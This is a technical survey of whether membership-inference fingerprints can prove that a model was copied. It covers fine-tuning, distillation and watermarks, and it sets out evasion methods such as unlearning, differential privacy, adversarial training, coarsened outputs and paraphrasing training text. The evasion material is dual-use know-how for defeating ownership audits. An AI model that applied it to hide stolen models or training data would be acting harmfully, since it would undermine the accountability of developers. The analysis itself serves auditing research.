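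Complete forgetting takes more training. After another 12.5 billion tokens, or about 100 per parameter, the 124-million-parameter model lost all its advantage on questions it had seen up to 144 times. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result for models with 1 billion parameters. Text inserted only during the first quarter of training, in some cases 256 times, left no measurable memory after the remaining 75 billion tokens, or about 75 per parameter.

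At 100 tokens per parameter, erasing such memories from a 7-billion-parameter model would take about 700 billion tokens. This is more than a quarter of the 2.46 trillion tokens used to train OLMo-7B, so the thief would save much less by stealing the model. At 200 tokens each, the 52,000 Alpaca examples would total only about 10 million tokens.

However, token counts alone are a poor guide to how much a model forgets. Fine-tuning Mistral for one pass over Alpaca reduced EverTracer's success rate from 100% to between 15% and 18%. Fine-tuning can disrupt memories much faster than continued pretraining, depending on the learning rate and which weights it changes. Bordt and colleagues also warn that random strings and other uniquely identifiable information may be forgotten differently from benchmark questions, and owners choose fingerprint samples because they are unusual.

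The variety of the new data also matters. When Bordt and colleagues trained their small model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, it stopped forgetting before the old questions' advantage disappeared. A thief who makes many passes over a small dataset may therefore leave part of the fingerprint intact. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) found that mixing in text similar to the original training data greatly reduces the loss of old abilities, and that the model can generate this text itself. A thief who did this to keep the stolen model's abilities might also preserve the fingerprint, although nobody appears to have tested this.

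A sample that seems forgotten may still contribute to a pooled test. Bordt and colleagues estimate from OLMo-7B's training settings that the model has probably forgotten the data from the first 40% of its training. Yet by combining very faint traces from many texts, Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the training order in most of the fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models they tested. Which individual examples a model has memorized can also change during training. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found that language models kept forgetting some email addresses and memorizing others, so a borderline result may depend on which version of the stolen model the thief released.

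An owner can prepare for this by fine-tuning copies of the model on several unrelated datasets before any dispute. Of the samples already chosen with shadow models, it is best to keep those that still have a low loss in every copy. The owner can also influence how long the model remembers the samples by choosing when they appear in training. In the Hubble experiments, models remembered text inserted in the last quarter of training better than text spread throughout, but Bordt and colleagues found the strongest memory for questions spread evenly across training. Given both results, an owner might do best to repeat the chosen samples throughout training and again near the end.

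## What distillation does to the fingerprint

Fine-tuning, pruning and merging all start from the stolen weights, so some of what the model memorized can remain in them. In distillation, a developer instead trains a new network, the *student*, on the outputs of the original model, the *teacher*. The student never receives the teacher's weights, so it can pick up a trace of a fingerprint sample only through those outputs. How much it picks up depends partly on the *transfer set*, the inputs for which the developer collects the teacher's outputs. Published results range from copies that an owner can identify with five samples to a copy with no detectable trace.

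### How a memory passes through the teacher's outputs

Suppose the teacher assigns a probability of 0.95 to the correct reading of the damaged character from the earlier example, while models that never trained on the scan assign it 0.10. If the transfer set contains that scan, the developer records the 0.95 and trains the student to match it. The student then has a loss of about 0.05 on the scan, much as if it had trained on the owner's label. This requires the developer to have the private scan.

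A similar input has a weaker effect. The transfer set might contain another photograph of the same bamboo slip. For that photograph, the teacher assigns the correct reading a probability of 0.60, while a teacher not trained on the scan would assign it 0.15 (both figures are invented). The student learns the reading from the photograph and may then read the scan correctly too.

If the transfer set is wholly synthetic, the scan can influence the student only by changing the teacher's outputs on generated inputs. If the teacher is an image generator, its outputs are the student's training images, so some of them would have to resemble the scan.

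In principle, distillation can pass on traces of the training data even when the queries are unrelated to it. If the simple classifier that Maini and colleagues analyzed has 1,000 weights and its interface returns the exact weighted total, a developer can query it with 1,000 random inputs and solve for every weight, including any trace of the training examples. Neural networks can have millions of weights or more, and their interfaces often return only rounded probabilities or a label, so a real student is a much less exact copy.

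However, a student can learn some of what its teacher memorized without training on those examples. *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data* found that students trained on *soft labels*, the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of its single best answer, reached non-trivial accuracy on data that the teacher had memorized but the students had never seen.

### Classifiers copied with the owner's own data

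Hu and colleagues tested VeriDIP on two kinds of copy, which they call extraction and distillation. In extraction, the student learns only from the teacher's predictions, while in distillation, half of the training loss comes from the teacher's predictions and half from the true labels. The table shows how many training samples the owner had to expose to reach a significance level of 0.01 with the likelihood ratio. In each cell, the first number is for random samples and the second for samples selected by the loss ratio η.

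| Dataset | Owner's model | Extracted copy | Distilled copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 23 → 5 | 87 → 5 | 47 → 5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 17 → 5 | 75 → 5 | 80 → 5 |
| Adult | 460 → 5 | 800 → 6 | 1,600 → 70 |
| Health | 250 → 8 | 2,500 → 28 | 2,200 → 125 |

The test identified every kind of copy, but it usually needed more samples than it did for the original. Hu and colleagues suggest that selected samples work well because the decision boundary around them carries over to the copy. Some copies were also less accurate. The extracted CIFAR-10 classifier classified 80.60% of new images correctly, compared with 86.76% for the original.

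As in the fine-tuning test, the copier held a random 40% of the owner's private training data, and here used it as the transfer set. The transfer set therefore contained 40% of the fingerprint samples on average, and these could account for much of the result. The increase from 23 random samples to 87 means that the extracted CIFAR-10 copy kept about 51% of the original signal, by the inverse-square relation applied earlier to forgetting. By the same calculation, the copies kept between 46% and 76% on the first three datasets and about a third on Health. If the samples in the transfer set had kept their full signal and the others had lost all of it, the average would be 40%. Most of the copies kept more than that, but this could be because a student that trains on less than half the data memorizes it more strongly than the teacher did.

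The results with five selected samples hint that samples outside the transfer set also left a trace. On average, the transfer set would contain two of the five. If the test flagged only those two and none of the five public samples, VeriDIP's formula would give a p-value of about 0.03, which is not low enough. Three flags would give about 0.003. But a random 40% of the data would include at least three of the five samples about 32% of the time, so luck can't be ruled out, and again there are no separate results for samples inside and outside the transfer set.

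A more basic problem with treating these results as evidence about distillation is that a rival who holds 40% of the owner's data could train a classifier directly on it, without querying the owner's model, and a membership test should flag that classifier too. The experiments show that an owner can catch a thief who has both query access and a large part of the private data, but an ordinary customer of a public interface has only query access.

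### A diffusion model copied with synthetic images

Jiang and colleagues tested the case where a copier has no private images. They generated 50,000 images with the owner's CIFAR-10 diffusion model, using a fast ten-step procedure, and then trained a new diffusion model from scratch with 256 passes over those images.

On the student, the membership test could no longer distinguish the owner's training images from others. Its AUC fell from 0.982 on the owner's model to 0.492 on the student, where 0.5 is chance. The share of members it identified at a nominal false positive rate of 0.001 fell from 75.3% to 0.0%. The procedure returned "rejected", although the student had learned everything from the owner's model. Jiang and colleagues describe this distillation attack as a boundary case, since their method is meant for suspect models that started from the stolen weights.

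The AUC is stronger evidence than the lack of hits. If the thresholds were right, even a model with no trace should produce a hit on about 0.1% of images, but the reported rate rounds to zero. The thresholds were probably too strict for this student, perhaps because a model that learned only from synthetic images is worse at restoring real ones. The AUC avoids this problem by comparing members and non-members on the student itself. With 5,000 images in each group, chance would typically move the AUC about 0.006 from 0.5, so 0.492 is consistent with no trace and would be unlikely if there were even a small average trace.

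A few images could still have left strong traces without noticeably changing the average. If 1% of the evidence images had left a perfect trace, the AUC would have risen by only about 0.005. Jiang and colleagues did not select their evidence images for influence, so their experiment is weak evidence about whether the most strongly memorized images would leave a trace after distillation.

### Does the transfer set explain the difference?

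The transfer set is the most obvious difference between the two experiments. Hu and colleagues gave the copier thousands of the very images they later used as evidence, while Jiang and colleagues gave it none. But several other things differed too:

- A classifier returns its judgment of an image that the copier chooses, so the copier can ask directly about a memorized image. The diffusion model returned new images, which would reveal a memory only if they resembled it.
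- Hu and colleagues could use samples chosen for their influence and compare each response with those of shadow models.
- Half of the distilled classifiers' training loss came from the true labels. This cannot explain the extracted copies, which learned only from predictions.

Jiang and colleagues' stricter threshold does not explain the gap. They require a p-value below one in a million, but even at Hu and colleagues' threshold of 0.01, the student would have needed 12 hits on 5,000 evidence images. To test the cause directly, researchers could distill one classifier separately with private images, similar public images and synthetic images, then run the same membership test on each student.

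Developers often propose distillation as a privacy measure, on the theory that the student is exposed to the private data only indirectly. *Students Parrot Their Teachers* (Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) had already tested this systematically with membership inference attacks against both the teacher's training data and the student's, and found that distillation alone gave only limited privacy in several domains. The attacks were strongest when the two training sets were similar, which suggests that the transfer set is at least part of the explanation. They also got stronger if the attacker could tamper with the teacher's training data, which an owner can always do but an outsider rarely can.

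They explain the leak by showing that an attack can succeed without querying the target model on any private training example. The attack instead queries the model on other inputs whose predictions depend heavily on the private examples, like the second photograph of the bamboo slip. The same approach might let an owner test a suspect model without revealing the fingerprint samples.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments varied how much the attacker knew about the teacher. In the hardest setting, attackers had to train their own substitute teachers, distill shadow students from them, and use those students to calibrate the likelihood ratio. The attack still identified up to about 1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%. That is too few to be useful against one person's record, but it could be enough for an owner testing many samples. At that rate, 1,000 fingerprint samples would give about ten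 hits. An unrelated model would produce that many only about once in ten million tests, assuming that the false positive rate was accurate and the results were independent.

Calibrating with shadow students matters because a test calibrated on ordinary shadow models can miss a faint distilled trace. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, models trained with the damaged character had a mean of 2.9 on the logit scale, and models trained without it had a mean of −2.2. Suppose a student gives the correct reading a probability of 0.5, which is 0 on that scale. Only about 3% of innocent models would be so confident. Yet a model that had never trained on the character would be almost 90 times as likely to give this response as one that had, because direct training usually produces much higher confidence. If students of teachers trained with the character had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation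 of 1, and the curve for innocent models stayed the same, such a student would be about six times as likely as an innocent model to give this response.

### Whose data leaks from a distilled language model?

For language models, the experiment closest to an ownership dispute is in *Membership and Memorization in LLM Knowledge Distillation*. The teacher had trained on private data, and the student learned from the teacher's responses to public data, so any leak of the private data came through those responses. The researchers tested six distillation techniques on seven language tasks, with teachers from the GPT-2, Llama 2 and OPT families. Every technique leaked membership information, in varying amounts, and students memorized 11.35% of the samples that their teachers had memorized.

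This result is more useful to owners than the diffusion result, because it suggests that a student can inherit memorized samples from its teacher even when the transfer set leaves out the private data. To use the 11.35% figure as evidence, an owner would also need to know how often students of unrelated teachers reproduce the same samples, because some passages are predictable or widely quoted.

*On Membership Inference Attacks in Knowledge Distillation* (Cui, Zhang and Pei, 2025) examines whether the teacher's training data is easier to detect in the teacher or in the student. It compares 12 teacher-student pairs, including BERT with DistilBERT and two sizes of Llama 3. The paper counts anything the teacher trained on as the student's training data too, so its results do not distinguish what the student memorized through the teacher from what it memorized by training on the same text.

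They found no consistent difference in overall accuracy, but concluded that students expose members more than teachers do. Their main example is a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and its 8-billion-parameter teacher. All the texts that the test classified correctly only on the student were members, and all those it classified correctly only on the teacher were non-members.

That pattern could simply mean that the test labelled more texts as members when it examined the student. Cui and colleagues chose their thresholds at random, subject to a minimum share of texts on each side. The test flagged an extra 33% of the members and 29% of the non-members on the student than on the teacher. Accuracy rose by 1.9 percentage points, from 49.9% on the teacher to 51.8% on the student, and both figures are close to guessing.

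The BERT results have a different flaw. One test was right only 10.3% of the time on BERT itself, far worse than guessing. The members came from a collection of books and the non-members from a set of instructions published in 2024, so the test was probably detecting the kind of text rather than membership. An owner can learn almost nothing from this study about whether a fingerprint survives distillation.

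In *on-policy distillation*, a newer technique, the student writes its own answers during training and the teacher supplies probabilities for each next token. *Leaky Students* (Lu, Patterson and colleagues, 2026) studied a version in which the teacher also sees a reference answer that the student never receives. For example, the teacher might be given a doctor's confidential notes while the student sees only the description of the case.

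The data that leaks here is the pairs of questions and reference answers used for distillation, not the data that originally trained the teacher. The reference answers reach the student only through the probabilities the teacher assigns to the text the student has written.

Measuring the student's loss on the reference answer hardly detects this. For one mathematics model the AUC was 0.516. Lu and colleagues instead sample eight answers from the student for each record and compare it with eight reference models trained in the same way without the record. For each token, they calculate

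gap = log probability under the student − highest log probability under any reference model

The score averages the gaps, counting negative gaps at a small fraction of their size. The signal is sparse, with only 7.08% of tokens showing a positive gap in the mathematics experiment. Most of the largest positive gaps there came from members.

Across 15 students trained on mathematics, medical questions or programming, the new test had an average AUC of 0.875, compared with 0.614 for the best existing method on each student. When the existing methods scored the same sampled answers, their best average was 0.826, so about four-fifths of the improvement came from examining what the student writes. At a false positive rate of 1%, the new test identified between 21% and 74% of members. A version that needs only the student's text had an average AUC of about 0.75.

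This test could help the owner of a private set of worked solutions show that somebody used them to train a model, even if the model never received the solutions as input. It does not show that the model was distilled from the owner's model, because the records belong to whoever ran the distillation. A rival who distilled a model through a public interface would normally supply the questions, so the test would reveal the rival's data. The technique also requires the teacher's probabilities for text the student generated, which an interface that returns only text does not provide.

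### A watermark that survives distillation

Some recent watermarks do not rely on membership. *The Shape of Ownership* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which the owner fine-tunes a model so that its conclusions on a chosen subject follow secret patterns of meaning, such as a particular relation between a calculation and its result. The owner then asks a suspect model 100 new questions on the subject and claims ownership if more than 22 answers fit the patterns. The paper tests distillation by training students on 1,000 of the marked model's answers and varying only the share that answer questions on mathematics, the chosen subject. When no answers were mathematical, the test missed the student. When 5% were, or 50 answers, 57 of the student's 100 answers fit the patterns, and with larger shares about 90 did. Five other watermarking methods failed at every share. A rival who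 wants the teacher's mathematical ability has to collect mathematical answers, most of which carry the mark, whereas ordinary answers may reveal nothing about a memorized training record. The distillation results come from a single model with 3 billion parameters.

### What a negative result is worth

If a membership test finds nothing in a suspected student, the result means little until the owner knows how often the same test catches real students. That rate is the test's *power*. A negative result changes the odds that the suspect is a copy as follows:

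odds after = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false positive rate for models)

Suppose the probability of copying is 50% before the test, and the test's false positive rate is 1%. If the test catches 90% of students, a negative result lowers that probability to about 9%. If it catches only 5%, a negative result lowers it to 49%. The experiment by Jiang and colleagues suggests that their test has very little power against students trained on synthetic images, so "rejected" is a misleading verdict for such a suspect. "Inconclusive", the term Maini and colleagues use, is more accurate.

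An owner can estimate the test's power by distilling the original model several times before any dispute, using the kinds of transfer set a rival might use. The estimate will apply only to similar transfer sets, because a test that detects every student trained on the owner's images may miss every student trained on public photographs. The owner could also use these trial students to find which fingerprint samples survive distillation, and keep those.

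The choice of score matters too. In the models that Lu and colleagues tested, the loss on reference answers alone revealed almost nothing, but a better score revealed clear traces. In the Holmes experiments, dataset inference likewise missed two copies made by querying a classifier.

If the suspected distillation went through the owner's interface, the owner may have better evidence than the original training data. The interface's logs would contain the transfer set, meaning every question the rival sent and every answer the model returned. The student would have trained directly on these pairs, so they are members of its training set in the ordinary sense, and detecting them doesn't depend on what the teacher memorized.

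Language models usually choose their answers partly at random, which would also give the owner a valid null hypothesis. For a logged question, the owner could generate 999 more answers from the same version of the model with the same settings, then check how the suspect ranks the answer the rival received. If the suspect's developer never used that answer, the answer has at most a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first, the same bound as for a canary. A single answer might affect the suspect too little to rank first, but the owner could combine the ranks from thousands of questions. The bound would fail if customers had published the logged answers, since an innocent developer could then have collected them from the web.

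## Deliberate removal and evasion

Fine-tuning and distillation can weaken a fingerprint even if the copier does not know about membership inference. A copier who expects a test can also try to defeat it by erasing memorized samples from a finished model, training a model to memorize little, or hiding from the tester what the model has memorized.

### Unlearning the samples an owner has revealed

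*Machine unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never trained on certain records. Retraining the model from scratch without those records does this exactly, but it requires the rest of the training data and another full training run. An approximate method that takes less computation is to train the existing model a little further until its loss on those records rises. Both methods require the copier to know which records to remove, so secret fingerprint samples are safe from targeted unlearning.

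Even a private check reveals the samples to the operator of the suspect model, who can log every query. The owner then has to assume that those samples will no longer identify later copies. An owner with 100 strong samples who reveals five in each dispute, the fewest that Hu and colleagues needed, would run out after 20 disputes. Szyller and colleagues suggest *oblivious inference*, a cryptographic technique that lets the operator compute an answer without seeing the input. But the operator would have to install compatible software, which a thief has no reason to do.

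Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *iSeal*, tested a similar scenario on language models, in which one thief learns a single secret prompt and its answer during a lawsuit and passes them to a second thief, who trains the model to unlearn them. Two older methods, which train a model to give preset answers to secret prompts, lost most of their success rate within the first few rounds of unlearning, while the models performed as well as before on other tasks. iSeal instead trains the model to decode messages that a secret external encoder has scrambled. One leaked pair reveals little about the others, and iSeal's success rate stayed at 100%.

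All three methods add their signal on purpose, which makes them watermarks in the sense used here, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about memorized training samples. A model may memorize each damaged character largely separately, and unlearning five of them would then leave a sixth intact. An owner could check this by unlearning a few samples from the original model and testing whether the rest are still memorized.

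Approximate unlearning could also leave its own trace. Suppose a thief pushed the model's confidence in the correct reading of the damaged character down to 0.0003. Under the curve for innocent models in the earlier likelihood-ratio example, fewer than one in a million would have confidence that low. A test for low losses alone would miss this, but a test for extreme values in either direction could catch it.

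### Why removing the most exposed samples exposes others

Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022), in *The Privacy Onion Effect*, studied what happens to the remaining records when somebody removes the most exposed ones and retrains. They trained 200,000 small models on random halves of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and ranked the images by how reliably the likelihood-ratio attack predicted their membership. They then removed the top 5,000 and repeated the procedure with the other 45,000.

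At a per-sample false positive rate of 0.01%, the attack originally identified 1.5% of all members, but only 0.1% of members among the 45,000 images that were to stay. Removing the exposed images made some of the remaining ones easier to identify. The attack then identified 0.6% of members among the 45,000, whereas the rate would have stayed at 0.1% if nothing else had changed.

A thief could therefore drop the most revealing tenth of the owner's data before training and still leave plenty of evidence. At the measured rates, the attack would correctly flag about 135 of the roughly 22,500 members in each model, with about two false alarms. The removal also reduced the models' accuracy by up to two percentage points.

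Two separate sets of 100,000 models agreed on 4,974 of the 5,000 most exposed images, so chance does not explain the effect. The smaller dataset does not explain it either, because removing 5,000 random images left the attack about as strong as before. The researchers also tested whether removing the most exposed images had freed capacity for the models to memorize others. They replaced those images with 5,000 randomly labeled ones from CIFAR-100, which should have used up the freed capacity, but the remaining images stayed just as exposed.

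They favor the explanation that similar images mask one another. They picked the ten images without duplicates whose exposure had risen most. Removing all 5,000 images had raised the attack's membership advantage on these ten (its true positive rate minus its false positive rate) from 0.42 to 0.80. Removing just 25 well-chosen images for each of the ten raised it by 0.22, more than half as much. For ten random images, the same procedure raised it only from 0.34 to 0.42.

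Masking matters when an owner chooses replacements, because an innocent developer has none of the owner's images, including those that mask others. For example, two scans of the same damaged character both rank low when shadow models leave out only one at a time, since each model can still learn the character from the other scan. An innocent model has seen neither scan and would probably misread both. An owner can find these masked candidates by leaving out groups of similar records together, and should rank the candidates again after revealing any of them.

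Carlini and colleagues retrained their models from scratch, so it is less clear how masking affects a stolen model after approximate unlearning. If the thief unlearns the first scan, the second might preserve the membership signal the thief tried to erase, or the unlearning might damage what the model memorized from both. Reserving some samples with close relatives and some without would protect the owner in either case.

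Masking also makes a membership test a poor way to confirm that unlearning worked. A record can go undetected because similar records mask it, then become detectable when someone removes those records.

### How differential privacy limits a membership test

Developers can also limit memorization during training. The strictest method is *differential privacy*, which guarantees that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any outcome. For every possible set of outcomes,

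P(outcome with the record) ≤ e^ε × P(outcome without the record) + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger privacy, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. The usual training method limits, or *clips*, the size of each record's gradient and then adds random noise to the combined update.

The differential privacy guarantee limits every membership test. If ε is 0.5, a test that flags a sample in 1% of the models trained without it can flag that sample in at most about 1.65% of the models trained with it, so a single record is almost useless as evidence.

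The differential privacy limit weakens quickly when the owner pools records, because each record multiplies it by e^ε. With ε = 0.5, the combined factor is e^2.5, or about 12, for five records and e^50 for 100, which is too large to be a limit in practice. Differential privacy therefore does not rule out a successful test with hundreds of samples, though such a test may still fail.

Hu and colleagues derived a limit for VeriDIP in particular:

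*p* ≥ 1 − Φ((e^ε − 1)√*n* / √(σ₀² + σ₁²))

For CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1 and ten samples, this gives a p-value of at least 0.156, which is too high to prove ownership. In experiments, VeriDIP also failed to verify any model trained at that level. However, a copier who used this protection would end up with a much less accurate model, since accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 76.71%, about ten percentage points below the ordinary model.

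At ε = 0.5, they calculate that the p-value could be as low as about 10⁻¹⁴, and they call the restriction negligible. Their formula is looser than necessary because it allows a membership advantage of up to e^ε − 1, or 0.65, while the definition of differential privacy allows only (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), or 0.24, ignoring δ. It also applies a limit on the average advantage to every individual test. A direct calculation gives a much stricter limit.

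### Can five records identify a private model?

With ε = 0.5 and δ = 10⁻⁵, Hu and colleagues report that five selected samples gave a p-value of 10⁻⁴ for the owner's CIFAR-10 model. They conclude that VeriDIP works as well on useful private models as on ordinary ones. The definition of differential privacy makes it possible to check this result:

1. Imagine training the same model without the five records. It is then innocent with respect to them, so a valid test would give a p-value of 10⁻⁴ or lower in at most one run in 10,000.
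2. Adding the five records can multiply that probability by at most e^2.5, or 12.2. The δ terms add at most about 0.00017.
3. The probability with the records is therefore at most 12.2 × 0.0001 + 0.00017, or about 0.0014.

A p-value this low should appear in no more than 0.14% of training runs, yet Hu and colleagues present it as the typical result. For Fashion-MNIST, they report a p-value of 10⁻⁶, which should appear in less than 0.02% of runs. Either the p-values or the privacy guarantee must be wrong.

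The p-values are too small to take literally. As shown earlier, an exact test with five samples in each group cannot give a p-value below about 0.004. A difference that gives 10⁻⁴ under the normal curve gives about 0.003 under the t-distribution. Repeating the calculation with 0.003 raises the limit to only about 4% of runs, so this correction alone cannot explain a typical result.

Another possibility is that the selected samples are easier than the public ones for any model. The p-value would then be low whether or not the model was trained on the five records, and however private the training was. VeriDIP's ordinary independent models had average p-values of around 0.1, which counts against this explanation, but the experiments with private training include no independent models.

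The reported accuracy suggests a problem with the privacy guarantee. The CIFAR-10 model was trained on 17,500 images and classified 84.49% of new images correctly, only 2.3 percentage points fewer than the ordinary model. *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale* (De, Berrada and colleagues, 2022) set a record of 81.4% for private training on CIFAR-10 without extra data. Its models could use the full training set and had to meet only ε = 8, a weaker guarantee that allows a factor of about 3,000 per record instead of 1.65. Starting from a network trained on public images could explain the higher accuracy, but Hu and colleagues mention no such step, and it would not explain the p-values.

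One possible cause is the way gradients were clipped. The description of the training method calls the clipping threshold a limit on "batch gradients", but the guarantee requires clipping each record's gradient separately. If the code clipped only the combined gradient of a batch, one unusual record could affect the model far more than the calculated ε allows. The phrase may just be loose wording. Researchers could test this by training the model many times with and without the five records and comparing how often each version gives a low p-value.

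The same doubt applies to the figures for stolen copies of private models. On the medical-records data, for instance, the number of selected samples needed to identify an extracted copy rose from 28 to 175 at ε = 0.5. If the models were less private than stated, copies of a model that actually met ε = 0.5 could require many more samples.

Differentially private training also has to happen before the model memorizes the samples. If a thief fine-tunes stolen weights with differential privacy, the guarantee covers the new data but not the data the owner had already trained the model on.

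### Adversarial training against dataset inference

Dataset inference measures how far a sample lies from the decision boundary, so a copier may be able to evade it by changing the boundary. Szyller and colleagues tested this with *adversarial training*, a standard method for making classifiers harder to fool. It replaces each training image with a version slightly altered to mislead the model, but keeps the correct label.

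The hypothetical thief in this experiment had stolen the owner's entire training set and used the same architecture, which should be the easiest kind of theft to detect. The table gives averages over five runs, each with ten private samples.

| Dataset and training method | Accuracy | Gap between private and public scores | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92% | 1.59 | about 10⁻²¹ |
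| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 86% | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 73% | 1.58 | about 10⁻³¹ |
| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 60% | 0.11 | 0.43 |

The test was inconclusive even though every image the thief used belonged to the owner. In the researchers' separate experiment on false accusations, an independent CIFAR-10 model had a p-value of about 10⁻⁸, so any threshold that caught this thief would also have accused that model's innocent developer.

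They tried to restore the test by letting it change the images more before giving up. With maximums ranging from 25 to 200 steps, the thief's average p-value stayed between 0.08 and 0.16 on CIFAR-10 and between 0.39 and 0.50 on CIFAR-100.

Evasion lowered the accuracy of the thief's model by 6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 13 on CIFAR-100. Szyller and colleagues point out that newer forms of adversarial training lose less accuracy, and that a thief with more data might recover some of the loss through fine-tuning. They expect the method to also work for a copier who trains on the original model's answers, but they did not test this. They also did not test the case of a thief who takes the weights. Such a thief might not have enough data for adversarial training.

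The experiment shows that one score fails, but the model may still retain information about its training data. Other researchers have found adversarially trained models more vulnerable to some membership attacks, and Szyller and colleagues suggest that these attacks could make dataset inference more robust. An owner could also train shadow models adversarially, so that the likelihood ratio reflects how such models' outputs differ between members and non-members.

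A trained authentication model might be harder to evade than a single distance score. MeFA uses such a model and reportedly withstands both common defenses and partial use of the protected data. Partial use is a weak form of evasion anyway, because the copier loses useful examples.

### Coarser answers and refused queries

The operator of a suspect model can reveal less of what the model memorized without erasing it, most simply by rounding the probabilities or returning only a label. In the damaged-character example, the invented curves gave a likelihood ratio of about 4,000 for a confidence of 0.93. If the interface rounds to one decimal place, it returns 0.9, which covers anything from 0.85 to 0.95, and the ratio falls to about 900. If it returns only a label, a correct answer gives a ratio of about 30, assuming that the model chooses the correct character whenever its confidence exceeds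 0.5.

A ratio of 30 is still useful, because four correct answers on unrelated characters of this kind would have a combined ratio of about 800,000 if the results were independent. Coarse answers weaken the evidence more when training changes a model's confidence without changing its choice. The operator's customers also lose information, which matters if they use the probabilities to decide which answers a person should check.

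Blind Walk needs only labels, but its hundreds of queries per image could prompt an operator to refuse to answer or to give random answers. Hu and colleagues call this a "detector attack" and infer that VeriDIP is immune to it because it queries each sample only once, but they did not test VeriDIP against a detector. A few ordinary-looking images would probably not stand out in normal traffic, but owners choose their samples for being unusual. An operator could also easily block any record that an earlier public proof had revealed.

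Another way to evade detection is to alter the model's answers. Xiong and colleagues applied six kinds of change to language models' responses, including deleting words, substituting synonyms and paraphrasing. Methods that required an exact match often failed, even when the only change was deleting words. Their own method tolerated the changes much better because it measures similarity and uses an error-correcting code. A membership test that checks whether a model continues a training text word for word would presumably have the same weakness as the exact-match methods.

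None of these measures would help an operator against a court-appointed expert with access to the weights. But Szyller and colleagues note that legal action is expensive, so an owner would probably use a black-box test first to decide whether to sue. If the operator makes that test inconclusive, the case may never reach an expert.

### Rewriting the training text

A developer can also rewrite someone else's texts before training, so that the original wording never appears in the training data. In *On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, Ertan, Böge and colleagues (2026) tested whether membership inference still works after such rewriting. They frame the problem as a dispute in which a prosecutor presents the original text, the accused may have rewritten it, and a judge cannot see the training data.

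SAGE uses a language model to paraphrase the prose in each document while keeping headings, citations and code unchanged. It tries up to three times and favors versions that keep the meaning but share few words with the original. It compares meanings using the internal features that the two texts activate in a separate small language model. A stricter version, SAGE-R, also drops the headings and other structural parts and removes names, numbers and dates.

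The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B for three passes on texts from arXiv, PubMed, Wikipedia, Hacker News and general web pages, and queried it with the original texts. The table shows results for the strongest attack, which compares the model's loss with a reference model's. Each range covers the five sources, and the identification rates are for a sample-level false positive rate of 1%.

| Training text | LoRA: AUC | LoRA: members identified | Full fine-tuning: AUC | Full fine-tuning: members identified |
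|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.84–0.92 | 12–20% | 1.00 | 100% |
| SAGE | 0.67–0.75 | 3–8% | 0.97–1.00 | 75–97% |
| SAGE-R | 0.57–0.63 | 1–6% | 0.73–0.93 | 18–60% |

Rewriting greatly weakened the evidence when the developer used LoRA. But after full fine-tuning, the attack still identified at least three-quarters of the texts rewritten with SAGE, although the model had seen only paraphrases of their prose. Some of that signal may come from the headings and citations that SAGE leaves unchanged. Without them, the attack still identified between 18% and 60% of the texts.

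Ertan and colleagues conclude that membership inference is not enough to prove that a developer used a particular text. They acknowledge that some signal remains but argue that rewriting shifts the scores, so a judge cannot rely on a fixed threshold. This objection is fair for a verdict about one text, but weaker when an owner has many texts and comparable unpublished ones for setting the threshold. The lowest identification rate for SAGE with LoRA was 3.2%. On 1,000 texts, that would give about 32 flags, compared with an expected ten for a model not trained on them. The chance of such a model producing at least 32 flags is less than one in ten million, if the false positive rate is accurate and the results are independent. The paper does not test pooled evidence, although it suggests combining results across several paraphrases of a text as future work.

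It is hard to judge from their experiment how much usefulness a developer would lose by using SAGE or SAGE-R. They asked three language models to grade the fine-tuned models' answers to 325 questions about the training texts. The average score was 47.8 before fine-tuning, 49.5 after training on the originals, 52.8 with SAGE and 49.1 with SAGE-R. They see no loss of usefulness, but training on the originals raised the score by only 1.7 points, so the questions hardly measured what the model had learned from the texts. The questions also avoided names and exact figures, the details that SAGE-R removes. On the Hacker News texts, the SAGE-R model scored 39.3, worse than the 42.1 of the model before fine-tuning.

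An earlier rewriting method, SOFT, had seemed to reduce membership attacks to guessing. Ertan and colleagues found that SOFT's published code saved only part of the fine-tuned model and then ran the attacks on the original pretrained model, which had never trained on the texts. When they corrected this error, SOFT offered less protection than SAGE.

Rewriting takes at least one language model call per document, which is manageable for fine-tuning but expensive for the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Rewriting also has to happen before training, so it can help a developer who took the owner's texts but not one who took the finished weights.
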